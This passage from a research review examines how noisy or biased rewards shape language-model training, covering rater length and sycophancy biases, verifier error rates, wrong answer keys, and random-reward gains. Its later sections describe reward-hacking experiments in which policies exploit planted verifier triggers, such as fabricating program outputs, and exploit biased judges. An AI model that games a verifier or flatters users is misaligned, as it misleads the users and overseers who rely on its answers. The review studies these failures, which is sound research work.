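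A stronger KL penalty didn't protect Gao and colleagues' policies and sometimes made them worse. If noise has already shrunk the margins, a stronger penalty only weakens the margins' influence further.

Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of noise matters and its type doesn't, but none of the three types they tested favoured a particular kind of reply. The first flipped labels at random, the second made errors more likely when two replies had similar true scores, and the third added a separate random error to each reply's score before comparing them. The better reply was always more likely to win, so the errors tended to cancel over many pairs. Gao and colleagues didn't test a bias shared by all the raters, which would not cancel.

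### Biases that raters share

Suppose one reply in each pair is better by 1 point, but raters mentally add 1.5 points to the longer reply. They choose the better reply 92% of the time when it is longer and 38% of the time when it is shorter. If the two cases are equally common, raters choose the worse reply 35% of the time, compared with 27% if they ignored length. The length bias makes the worse reply the majority choice in half of the pairs. Randomly flipping about 17% of the unbiased choices would produce the same 35% error rate without changing the majority choice in any pair.

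Adding raters with the same taste would repeat the error, just as adding labellers who share Ben's belief would. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may err in the same direction, and that quality control based on agreement can't remove such shared errors.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer replies are over-represented among the winners in real preference data, and that reinforcement learning dramatically amplifies a slight bias of this kind. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models that judge replies favoured the wordier one 60.1% of the time and the more structured one 89.5% of the time. The paper traces such biases to imbalances in the training data.

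Raters' preference for agreement with the user is more worrying because agreement can conflict with the truth. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study replies that endorse a user's false belief. They show that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the reward favours such replies when the log-odds of preferring an agreeing reply to a correcting one are above zero on average. The reward can therefore favour correction even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose they prefer agreement by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten, but prefer correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The average is then slightly below zero, so the reward favours correction.

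If raters prefer agreement by 60 to 40 in every comparison, the reward model scores it 0.4 points higher. Suppose a policy endorses false beliefs in 20% of its replies before training. Under a KL penalty, the formula for the best policy raises this to 36% with β at 0.5 and to 94% with β at 0.1. Training can therefore turn a mild shared preference into a much stronger habit than the raters' choices show.

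To see how common such rewards are, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. With the same reward model, picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

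Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or AI judges, which might avoid inheriting people's biases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it would. The paper fitted a reward model to the judgements of Gemma, a Google language model, which was following Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward still favoured it.

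### Errors that depend on the items compared

Patterned errors can also be fairly harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and compared random label errors with what it calls systematic shift noise. With shift noise, average benchmark accuracy stayed between 81% and 85%, close to the 84% with clean labels. Random errors reduced accuracy more. A shift along a rating scale may change how strongly one reply is preferred without changing which reply is preferred.

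Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested other patterns of noise on simulated control tasks, where the true score is known. In one task, where scores closer to zero are better, the learner had to balance a pole on a cart, and a small vision-language model chose between pairs of images. The model chose wrongly 46% of the time, yet the learner finished with a score of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random. Most of the model's mistakes involved nearly identical images, and confusing two almost equally good positions misleads the learner very little.

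Errors elsewhere can do far more damage. The table gives a simulated running robot's final scores, averaged over five runs. Higher scores are better.

| Which preferences are wrong | 10% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 652 | 309 |
| Mostly pairs of similar movements | 585 | 270 |
| Pairs the reward model is least sure about | 550 | 2 |
| Pairs chosen for both similarity and uncertainty | 562 | 0.04 |

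The cases the reward model is uncertain about change as it learns, so errors targeted at them keep affecting the cases where correct labels would help most. Results varied considerably between runs and between robots. At a 40% error rate, errors in the uncertain cases did about as much harm as random errors for a walking robot.

The learner in the table used RIME, a method that filters out or reverses labels to which the reward model assigns low probability. RIME was designed for uniform random errors. Li and colleagues compared it with three methods that don't correct for noise, and RIME failed to perform best in 94% of cases for the running robot and in more than half of cases for two others.

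### What noise-robust training recovers

A reward model that filters its own training data tends to keep the examples that fit its existing mistakes. Zhang, Jing and colleagues therefore train two reward models side by side, and each picks the pairs that the other will learn from. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, this raised accuracy on the outside benchmark from 61% to 69% for Skywork and from 64% to 74% for HH-RLHF. Skywork's result was still well below the 84% from ordinary training on the original labels. For HH-RLHF, the method also raised accuracy from 67% to 78% without the added flips, so some of the gain there was unrelated to them.

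Xu, Ye and colleagues instead estimate a flip probability for each pair and use it in the flip formula during training. If the estimate is above 50%, training in effect reverses the label. They tested the method on a small language model with simulated flips that depended on properties such as the length of the replies. With 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback flipped, DPO's accuracy at picking the better reply fell from 68% to 52%. A version of DPO that corrects for a uniform flip rate scored 48%, and the new method scored 71%.

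That is an almost complete recovery, but Xu, Ye and colleagues helped the method by giving it the lengths of the replies, one of the properties that determined the flips. The method receives only the average length of the two replies and the size of the difference, which stay the same if the replies swap places. It can therefore learn that people make more mistakes on long pairs, but it cannot represent a preference for the longer reply.

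*CleanRM* uses a small set of trusted labels, equal in size to 5% of the training data, to estimate the noise in the rest. It adjusts its estimates until the corrected labels resemble the trusted ones given to similar replies. Pan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model could predict. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that always guessed the average would score 0.

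| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on noisy labels | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Best method without trusted labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| *CleanRM* | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary training did not require trusted labels. Estimating noise item by item mattered more than having them. When Pan and colleagues made *CleanRM* use one flip rate for the whole HelpSteer dataset, its score fell from 0.34 to 0.10. The trusted labels in these tests were the datasets' original ones, so any bias that the original judges shared was treated as correct.

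Someone usually has to identify a shared bias before it can be corrected. In *From Constitutions to Control*, increasing the explicit penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced how much ratings of the same content depended on whether users said they liked or disliked it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from making sycophancy more common, but applying it requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* retrained reward models on examples designed to counter their known biases. This reduced miscalibration, a measure of how far the models' preferences differ from people's, by an average of only 6.9%.

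Even a well-known bias, such as the one towards longer answers, can be hard to correct. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods that made reward models less sensitive to length but also less accurate overall. Both methods more than doubled the models' failures on prompts where people had good reason to want a longer answer. The paper also warns that suppressing one bias can redirect training towards others. *BA-DPO* (2026), which estimates a separate bias for each annotator, found that correcting for length left a second bias in place.

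## Reward errors the learner cannot exploit

Checking answers with a program avoids raters' shared tastes, but programs make mistakes too. Many of these are mistakes that a policy can't learn to trigger, because they occur at random or affect only a single problem, as when its answer key has a misprint. The harm they do depends mainly on whether correct attempts still receive more reward than incorrect ones.

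### How random errors shrink the signal

GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, which often contains 8 or 16 attempts. The rescaling step then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The result is the attempt's advantage, which sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the attempt's probability. If one attempt in four is right, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

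Now suppose the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, at random. A right attempt earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2, so the gap between them is 0.5 instead of 1. In general, the gap is

*J* = (1 − false-negative rate) − false-positive rate.

The gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers is Youden's index, *J*. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often. Subtracting the group's average takes the same amount from every attempt, so the gap stays at *J*. If both error rates equal *h*, then *J* is 1 − 2*h*, the same factor by which random label flips shrink the gap between good and bad rules in supervised learning.

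Dividing by the standard deviation changes the result somewhat, as Gupta and Joshi point out. If the policy gets half its attempts right, the standard deviation is about 0.5 with or without the errors, and the gap in advantages falls from 2 to about 1, in proportion to *J*. If the policy gets 90% right, correct rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 and give a gap of 3.3, while noisy rewards have a standard deviation of 0.48 and give a gap of only 1.05. The errors therefore slow learning by more than expected from *J* when the policy is nearly always right, and the same happens when it is nearly always wrong.

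### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this gap to predict the whole course of training. In their simplest case, an attempt is either good or bad, and *p* is the probability that the policy writes a bad one. With small updates, *p* changes at the rate

−η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. If *J* is above zero, bad attempts die out. If it is zero, the policy drifts without systematically improving, and if it is negative, bad attempts take over. Noise that leaves *J* positive changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. A policy that never writes a good attempt stays where it is whatever the verifier does, because 1 − *p* is then zero.

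Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as long when *J* is 0.5. This holds while the policy solves about half its problems, but their formula implies a much longer delay near the end of training. The remaining error eventually falls as the inverse square of training time if the verifier is perfect, but only as the inverse of training time if there are any false negatives. Cutting the error to a hundredth then requires a 100-fold increase in training time instead of a 10-fold one.

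To test the prediction, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran unit tests on each program and then reversed some of the results at random. The model initially scored about 12.8% on new problems, and the table shows its score after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs.

| *J* | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Accuracy on new problems |
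|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row. The collapse at −0.1 may be partly due to the length limit, since a worsening policy may write longer answers that hit the limit and automatically earn zero, which lowers *J* further. The experiment provides less evidence about the final level, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether they would have caught up.

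False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same *J* of 0.3, and the formula may explain why. At the start, when about 13% of programs are right, the verifier that rejects 70% of right programs passes about 4% of all programs, while the one that accepts 70% of wrong programs passes about 74%. The first verifier's rewards are rarer and so have a smaller standard deviation, which makes the gap in advantages about 1.6, compared with 0.7 for the second. Rad and colleagues instead cite the late-training rates in support of their result, but those rates favour a verifier with no false negatives, and none of these policies got far enough for them to matter.

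### Errors that reverse a whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, mostly studied errors that affect every attempt at a problem at once. With some probability, they reversed every test result for all the attempts at a problem.

That sounds worse than scattered errors, but it keeps more of the signal. If one attempt in four is right, reversing the group changes the rewards from 1, 0, 0, 0 to 0, 1, 1, 1. The average rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. If this happens to a fraction *h* of groups, the expected advantage of an attempt with true advantage *A* is

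(1 − *h*)*A* − *hA* = (1 − 2*h*)*A*.

At a 20% error rate, four out of five updates move the policy in the right direction, and the average update is 60% of its usual size. Clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update, makes the formula inexact once the policy has moved far from the version that generated the attempts.

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others, scoring each program by the share of its three tests it passed. The model scored 0.487 before training. Each row of the table gives the average score at two fixed points late in training, over four to six runs.

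| Groups reversed | Average score | Difference from clean (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The losses are small up to 30% noise, but at 20% the interval includes both a slight gain and a loss of almost three points. The interval covers only differences between training runs on the same 90 problems, so it could be wider with another set of problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites this work as showing that training tolerates up to 15% noise with little loss. The September 2026 version, however, says that its results don't establish a general threshold.

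Some of the improvement also had little to do with judging programs correctly. Answers without a properly marked block of code lost 0.25 points, and the researchers never reversed that penalty. Even with half the groups reversed, the policy could still learn to finish its answer in the required format. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from this and how much came from better programming.

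Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, had already found a similar tolerance in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems and reversed the rewards for all attempts at randomly chosen questions. With 40% of questions reversed, so that *J* was only 0.2, the model's score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose from about 5% to a best of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. At 50%, where *J* is zero, training collapsed.

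A simpler experiment suggests why the loss was so small. Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking the answers. The model's score still rose from 5% to a peak of 70.2%, then declined as its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of room before giving an answer. To improve that much without answer checking, the model must already have been able to solve many of the problems. A weak signal was enough in this setting because the reward mostly had to bring out an existing ability.

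The tolerance was smaller on open-ended requests, where Lv and colleagues used reward models of different accuracy. A policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model beat one trained with a 75% accurate model by a net margin of only 4% of comparisons, but it beat one trained with a 65% accurate model by 25%. The 65% accurate model's scores also varied less, so its errors may not explain the whole difference.

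### When random errors do lasting damage

When the training budget is fixed, slower learning leaves the model worse at the end of training. A small *J* also makes each update less reliable. The formula describes the average update, but each group has only a handful of attempts, so chance can easily hide a small gap in reward between right and wrong attempts. As with noisy labels, detecting a gap one fifth as large takes roughly 25 times as many attempts.

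A KL penalty can make the accuracy lost to verifier noise permanent, because training settles where the penalty balances the reward. Suppose a policy starts out right half the time and the penalty strength β is 0.25. Under the usual formula for the best policy, which leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a perfect verifier brings it to 98% and a verifier with *J* = 0.5 brings it to 88%. More training doesn't close the gap. Rad and colleagues derive a similar balance point for GRPO. But the penalty also stops the policy from collapsing completely when *J* is negative.

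Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes through the data and no clipping. Random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring clipping raised the noisy result by about 6 points in a short test, so part of the drop came from the training setup.

Scattered errors can also do more harm than whole-group errors at the same rate. Plesner and colleagues compared the two at a 10% rate:

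| Errors strike | Qwen3 8B, best score | GLM4 9B, best score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one attempt | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one attempt | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The expected reward for any given attempt is the same in all four noisy rows. The difference arises when the algorithm compares attempts within a group. Suppose all 16 attempts are right. Reversing the rewards for the whole group gives 16 zeros, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. Reversing a single reward gives 15 ones and a zero, and the attempt with the zero gets an advantage of −3.9 although it was right. When each reward has a 10% chance of reversal, more than four in five all-correct groups contain at least one reversal. All-correct groups become common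 as the policy improves, so scattered errors may do most of their harm late in training. However, most of the noisy rows rest on only one or two runs.

Lv and colleagues assumed the opposite, that scattered flips would slow training but barely affect the final result, so they reversed the rewards for whole questions. They used PPO, an older algorithm in which a separate network estimates the expected reward, so they didn't divide by a small group's standard deviation. This difference could explain why the two accounts disagree, but neither team ran the comparison that would settle it.

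The outcome also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' setup when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although *J* was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning ability. The same model also deteriorated with correct rewards in Plesner and colleagues' programming runs, where its score peaked at 0.658 and ended at 0.505. The theory assumes small, stable updates, and a model that is already unstable may collapse before the average direction of the signal can affect what it learns.

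### Answer keys that stay wrong

Unlike a random flip, a misprint in an answer key is there every time the policy returns to the problem. Suppose the problem is 17 × 23, which is 391, and the key has 381. If a policy answers 391 in 10 of 16 attempts and 381 in 2 of the other 6, only the two 381s earn a reward. The false-negative rate on this problem is 100% and the false-positive rate is 33%, so *J* is −0.33. *J* can never be above zero on a problem with a wrong key. The average over the dataset may still be positive, but further training does not correct the signal on this problem.

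If no attempt gives 381 as its answer, they all earn zero and the misprint only wastes the problem. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) therefore divides wrong labels into active ones, which the policy can produce, and inactive ones, which it can't. It also finds that performance on correctly and wrongly labelled problems improves at a similar rate early in training and diverges later. Image networks likewise often learn the right rule before they memorise wrong labels.

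The best-known evidence that policies can learn from incorrect labels comes from an experiment in which some of the labels were correct. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own supposedly incorrect answers and found large gains on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang, in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of these answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and sometimes the checker had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to every problem, compared the labels with these lists, and removed the 16.4% of labels that were correct. A hand check of 100 of the judging model's decisions found no mistakes.

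A model trained on the remaining 12,769 wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers. It scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Even a small share of wrong labels lowered scores, and the drop grew from 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong to 9.8 with 100% wrong. Five algorithms that might have limited the damage did about as well as ordinary GRPO when half the labels were wrong.

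The model had written these labels itself, so it received 149% more reward on them than on correct labels. Its answers also became less varied, and Zhu and Kang describe this as a loop of confirmation bias. When they used random whole numbers as labels instead, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. This is surprising, since few attempts should match a random number. It may be because a single match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.9, so a rare chance match can have a large effect.

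Real mistakes in training data also lowered scores. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples than on the originals. BIRD is widely used, although this error rate is much higher than most developers would knowingly accept.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found more tolerance when they replaced correct answers with a model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models trained on mathematics did almost as well with up to 30% of the answers wrong as with none wrong. Llama models on mathematics, and Qwen models on problems about graphs, did clearly worse once half were wrong. Llama earned nearly the same training reward at every noise level, which suggests that it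 was memorising the answers it was given. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model had learned earlier. Llama tolerated wrong answers better after they first trained it on worked reasoning, but not after training on final solutions alone.

The two sets of results are closer than they look, because a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise can be described as either a measurable drop or nearly clean performance. Rahman and colleagues also kept only problems that the model solved some of the time, so the model could learn from every problem with a correct answer key.

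Zhu and Kang also object that random flips poorly model the rule-based checkers developers normally use, because such a checker gives the same verdict on the same answer each time. Lv and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether policies can tolerate the consistent errors a bad answer key produces, since the errors they tested could change each time an answer was checked.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

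Persistent reward errors can be harmless if the reward accepts wrong answers but doesn't reject right ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained two versions of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks. One was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using a newer set of about 105 per task, which catches many more mistakes. Everything else was the same, including the 400 training steps and the five random starting points.

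The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new tasks, the model trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.75. The researcher had decided in advance that a gap below 1.5 points would not count as a meaningful loss. Two other small models gave similar results.

Of 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones, about 48% were definitely wrong, so the original tests did accept incorrect programs. Most of the rest failed because of quirks in the newer tests or remained in doubt. The audit before training counted how many of the untrained model's programs passed only the weak tests. Tasks with more such programs tended to produce more false positives in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

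The advantage calculation helps explain why so many false positives did so little harm. A wrong program that passes the tests earns the same reward as a right one, so training does not favor it over the right one. Weak tests leave that mistake in place but still remove others, and *J* stays above zero as long as the tests pass the right programs and catch some wrong ones. The misprinted key, by contrast, rewards the wrong answer more than the right one.

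Training also didn't increase the share of these programs, which stayed flat for two of the models and fell for the third. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. In the largest group of false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick for training to reinforce. A larger model with more training might find one, and policies that do can collapse even when the initial error rate is low.

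A verifier can also be too inaccurate for this reasoning to hold. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter model as the judge, the policy's true score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with the unit tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect ones. They did only one run with each judge, and each judge scored programs from a different policy, so the comparison doesn't prove that false positives caused the fall.

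### Gains from random rewards

If *J* is zero, the theory predicts no systematic improvement. Yet Shao and colleagues also reported that Qwen2.5-Math models improved when rewards were random. The result attracted attention because it seemed to show that the content of the reward hardly mattered. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, but none is complete.

Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping explained the gains from random rewards. Clipping in GRPO commonly stops an update from raising any word's probability by more than about 20% of its current value. A word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but a word at 90% can reach 100% before it hits the limit. Random updates could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write, which for Qwen is often sound mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this and finds that clipping under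 random rewards mainly makes the model's outputs less varied. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) still found large gains with clipping switched off, but its rewards depended on the format and length of the answer, so they contained some useful information and don't test the purely random case.

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that meaningless rewards push the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) generated new arithmetic problems to rule out stored answers. On these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards, barely and erratically with random ones, and collapsed with inverted ones, as *J* predicts. Memorised answers can't be the full explanation, though, because *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* also found gains on competition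 problems published after Qwen's release.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* offers a third account, based on the strength of the model. A model that is usually right writes few wrong answers, so random rewards seldom reinforce one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this using OLMo, a language model whose developers publish copies from different stages of training. One copy came from the end of general training and the other from shortly after the switch to more specialised data. Both copies trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards, 16 times each.

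| Who wrote the attempts | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

Since both learners saw the same rewarded mistakes, the number of mistakes can't explain why the later copy gained more. The problems were newly generated, which is also evidence against memorised answers as the cause. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates sometimes bring out an ability that the model has but doesn't yet use. In another test, they replaced the questions with meaningless strings. One run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, but no run got above 23% without it.

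The most striking figures, however, come from the best runs. The later copy gained 66.5 points in its best run on the earlier copy's attempts, but only 4.5 on average. Picking the best of 16 runs by test score uses information about which answers are right, even though the rewards contained none. Averages can also mislead when a model starts low, because a copy at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but could gain far more from random changes.

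Other experiments with uninformative rewards had worse results. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 points in Rad and colleagues' runs at *J* = 0, and training collapsed in Lv and colleagues' runs with rewards reversed on half the questions. Random rewards seem to bring out an ability a model already has, but only in some models and some runs. A developer who wants to teach a model something it can't yet do would still need rewards that favour right answers.

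## Reward errors the learner can find and exploit

A verifier's error rate depends on which outputs it checks, and training changes those outputs. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer, plus any answer that ends with "QED". The untrained policy is right 10% of the time and ends 2% of its answers with "QED", at the same rate for right and wrong answers. The verifier therefore accepts 2% of wrong answers, and its *J* is 0.98.

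Training then makes rewarded outputs more common. If it made every rewarded output more likely by the same factor, the policy would end up right about 85% of the time, and all its remaining wrong answers would end with "QED". The verifier would accept them all, so the false-positive rate would rise from 2% to 100% and *J* would fall to zero, even though the verifier had not changed.

The real outcome can be worse, because "QED" works on every problem while a right answer usually works on only one. A network uses the same adjustable numbers for all problems, so a reward for "QED" on one problem makes "QED" more likely on the others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) isolated this effect with a tiny network and 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and exactly one wrong answer, so the number of errors was the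 same in every version.

Before training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When few problems shared a wrong answer, training on the other problems, which did not reward it, lowered its probability. When each problem had a different wrong answer, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share ended at 16% on average, and with larger updates it rose by 60 percentage points. The 16% average depends on one bad run in ten, but the larger rise appeared in every run. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered.

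This could explain why the weak software tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did so little harm. Different wrong programs passed each task's tests, and their share still hadn't grown when training ran twice as long. Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis because they haven't measured it in a full-sized language model.

### Errors planted in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on exploitable errors. They trained policies, mainly Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. At each of 500 steps, the policy attempted 64 problems four times each and was updated with a variant of GRPO. No problem came up at more than one step, so memorised answers couldn't affect the results.

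The researchers planted one flaw at a time in a perfect verifier. The table shows how often the trained policies were right on 500 new problems.

| What the verifier did wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
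| Rejected right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and the rejected format mostly only delayed learning. The exception was OLMo with half its right answers rejected, which was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped.

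Accepting nearly right answers caused a plateau. By about step 50, the policy had learned to get close, so the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer. All four attempts at a problem then usually earned the same reward, so the reward did not push the policy toward exact answers.

"Certainly" also caused a plateau, but "python" caused a collapse, although the verifier treated the two words identically. The outcomes differed because training also reinforced the way of answering that came with each word, and the one that came with "python" skipped the calculation. Given 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, a policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then worked out the right answer, 79.637. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote a short program and then made up its output, −33.054.

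The same three outcomes appeared with two other training algorithms, with three random starting points, and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Which triggers take hold

To predict which outcome a trigger would cause, Egashira and colleagues defined its conditional advantage. They took all the outputs that contained the trigger *t*, calculated the advantage each would have had under a perfect verifier, and averaged the results:

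*C*(*t*) = average of *A*\*(*y*) over the outputs *y* that contain *t*.

With one right attempt in four, the advantages are again 1.73 for the right one and −0.58 for each wrong one. If a phrase appears in the right attempt and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is the average of those two numbers, about 0.58. If it appears only in wrong attempts, the average is −0.58. A positive value means that outputs with the phrase tend to be better than average.

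The researchers estimated this value for three-word phrases in 10,240 outputs from the untrained OLMo model. They then trained about 60 policies, each with a verifier that accepted any output containing one particular phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
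| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases are part of correct working, as in "add 776.7711 to the result". They spread even when they are fairly rare at first, because training on right answers also makes them more common. Once they are in every output, the policy earns full reward whether or not its sum is right, and accuracy stops improving.

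The last two phrases are almost equally correlated with wrong answers, but one was twice as common as the other. The policy learned to answer correctly without writing "let me verify", and the flaw did almost no harm. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, and the policy ended up repeating those instructions over and over instead of answering.

A common trigger starts with an advantage because it contributes to more of the early updates. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), this advantage can reinforce itself, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically. Accepted errors push the policy towards producing more of them in proportion to their share of all accepted outputs, so each gain in share strengthens the push. But if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour right answers over accepted errors,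 the errors' share can fall even though the verifier rewards them.

Gupta and Joshi summarise the arithmetic results by saying that the drop in accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. The results for the four phrases don't fit this simple product. The product is negative for "let me verify", which finished with the highest accuracy, and only about twice as negative for "reason step by", which finished with the lowest. A threshold seems more likely, where a harmful trigger either takes over early or dies out.

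Conditional advantage has two limits as a forecasting tool. All the tested phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs, so the experiment provides little evidence about triggers that are very rare at first. To calculate it, someone must already suspect the trigger and have correct marks for a sample of outputs.

The forecast also applies to only one policy. A version of Qwen that already followed instructions never wrote "python", so the flaw that had ruined the other models had no effect. But accepting nearly right answers, which only held the base models back, made this one collapse at most of the margins of error tested. It could already get close to the right answer, so improving further added little reward.

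Something similar happens when a language model grades open-ended replies. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a bias in such a judge by adding a bonus to its scores for a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The policy exploited six of eight biases, starting between step 68 and step 478. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other two rewarded behaviour too rare for the policy to discover. On instruction-following tasks, the policy exploited the favoured words by step 116, and these had been about as common in good replies as in bad ones. Self-praise, whose odds of appearing were half as high in good replies, took until step 478. Six runs are too few to establish that a bias takes longer to exploit when it rewards something more common in bad replies, but this pattern agrees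 with the arithmetic results.

### Fewer errors, more harm

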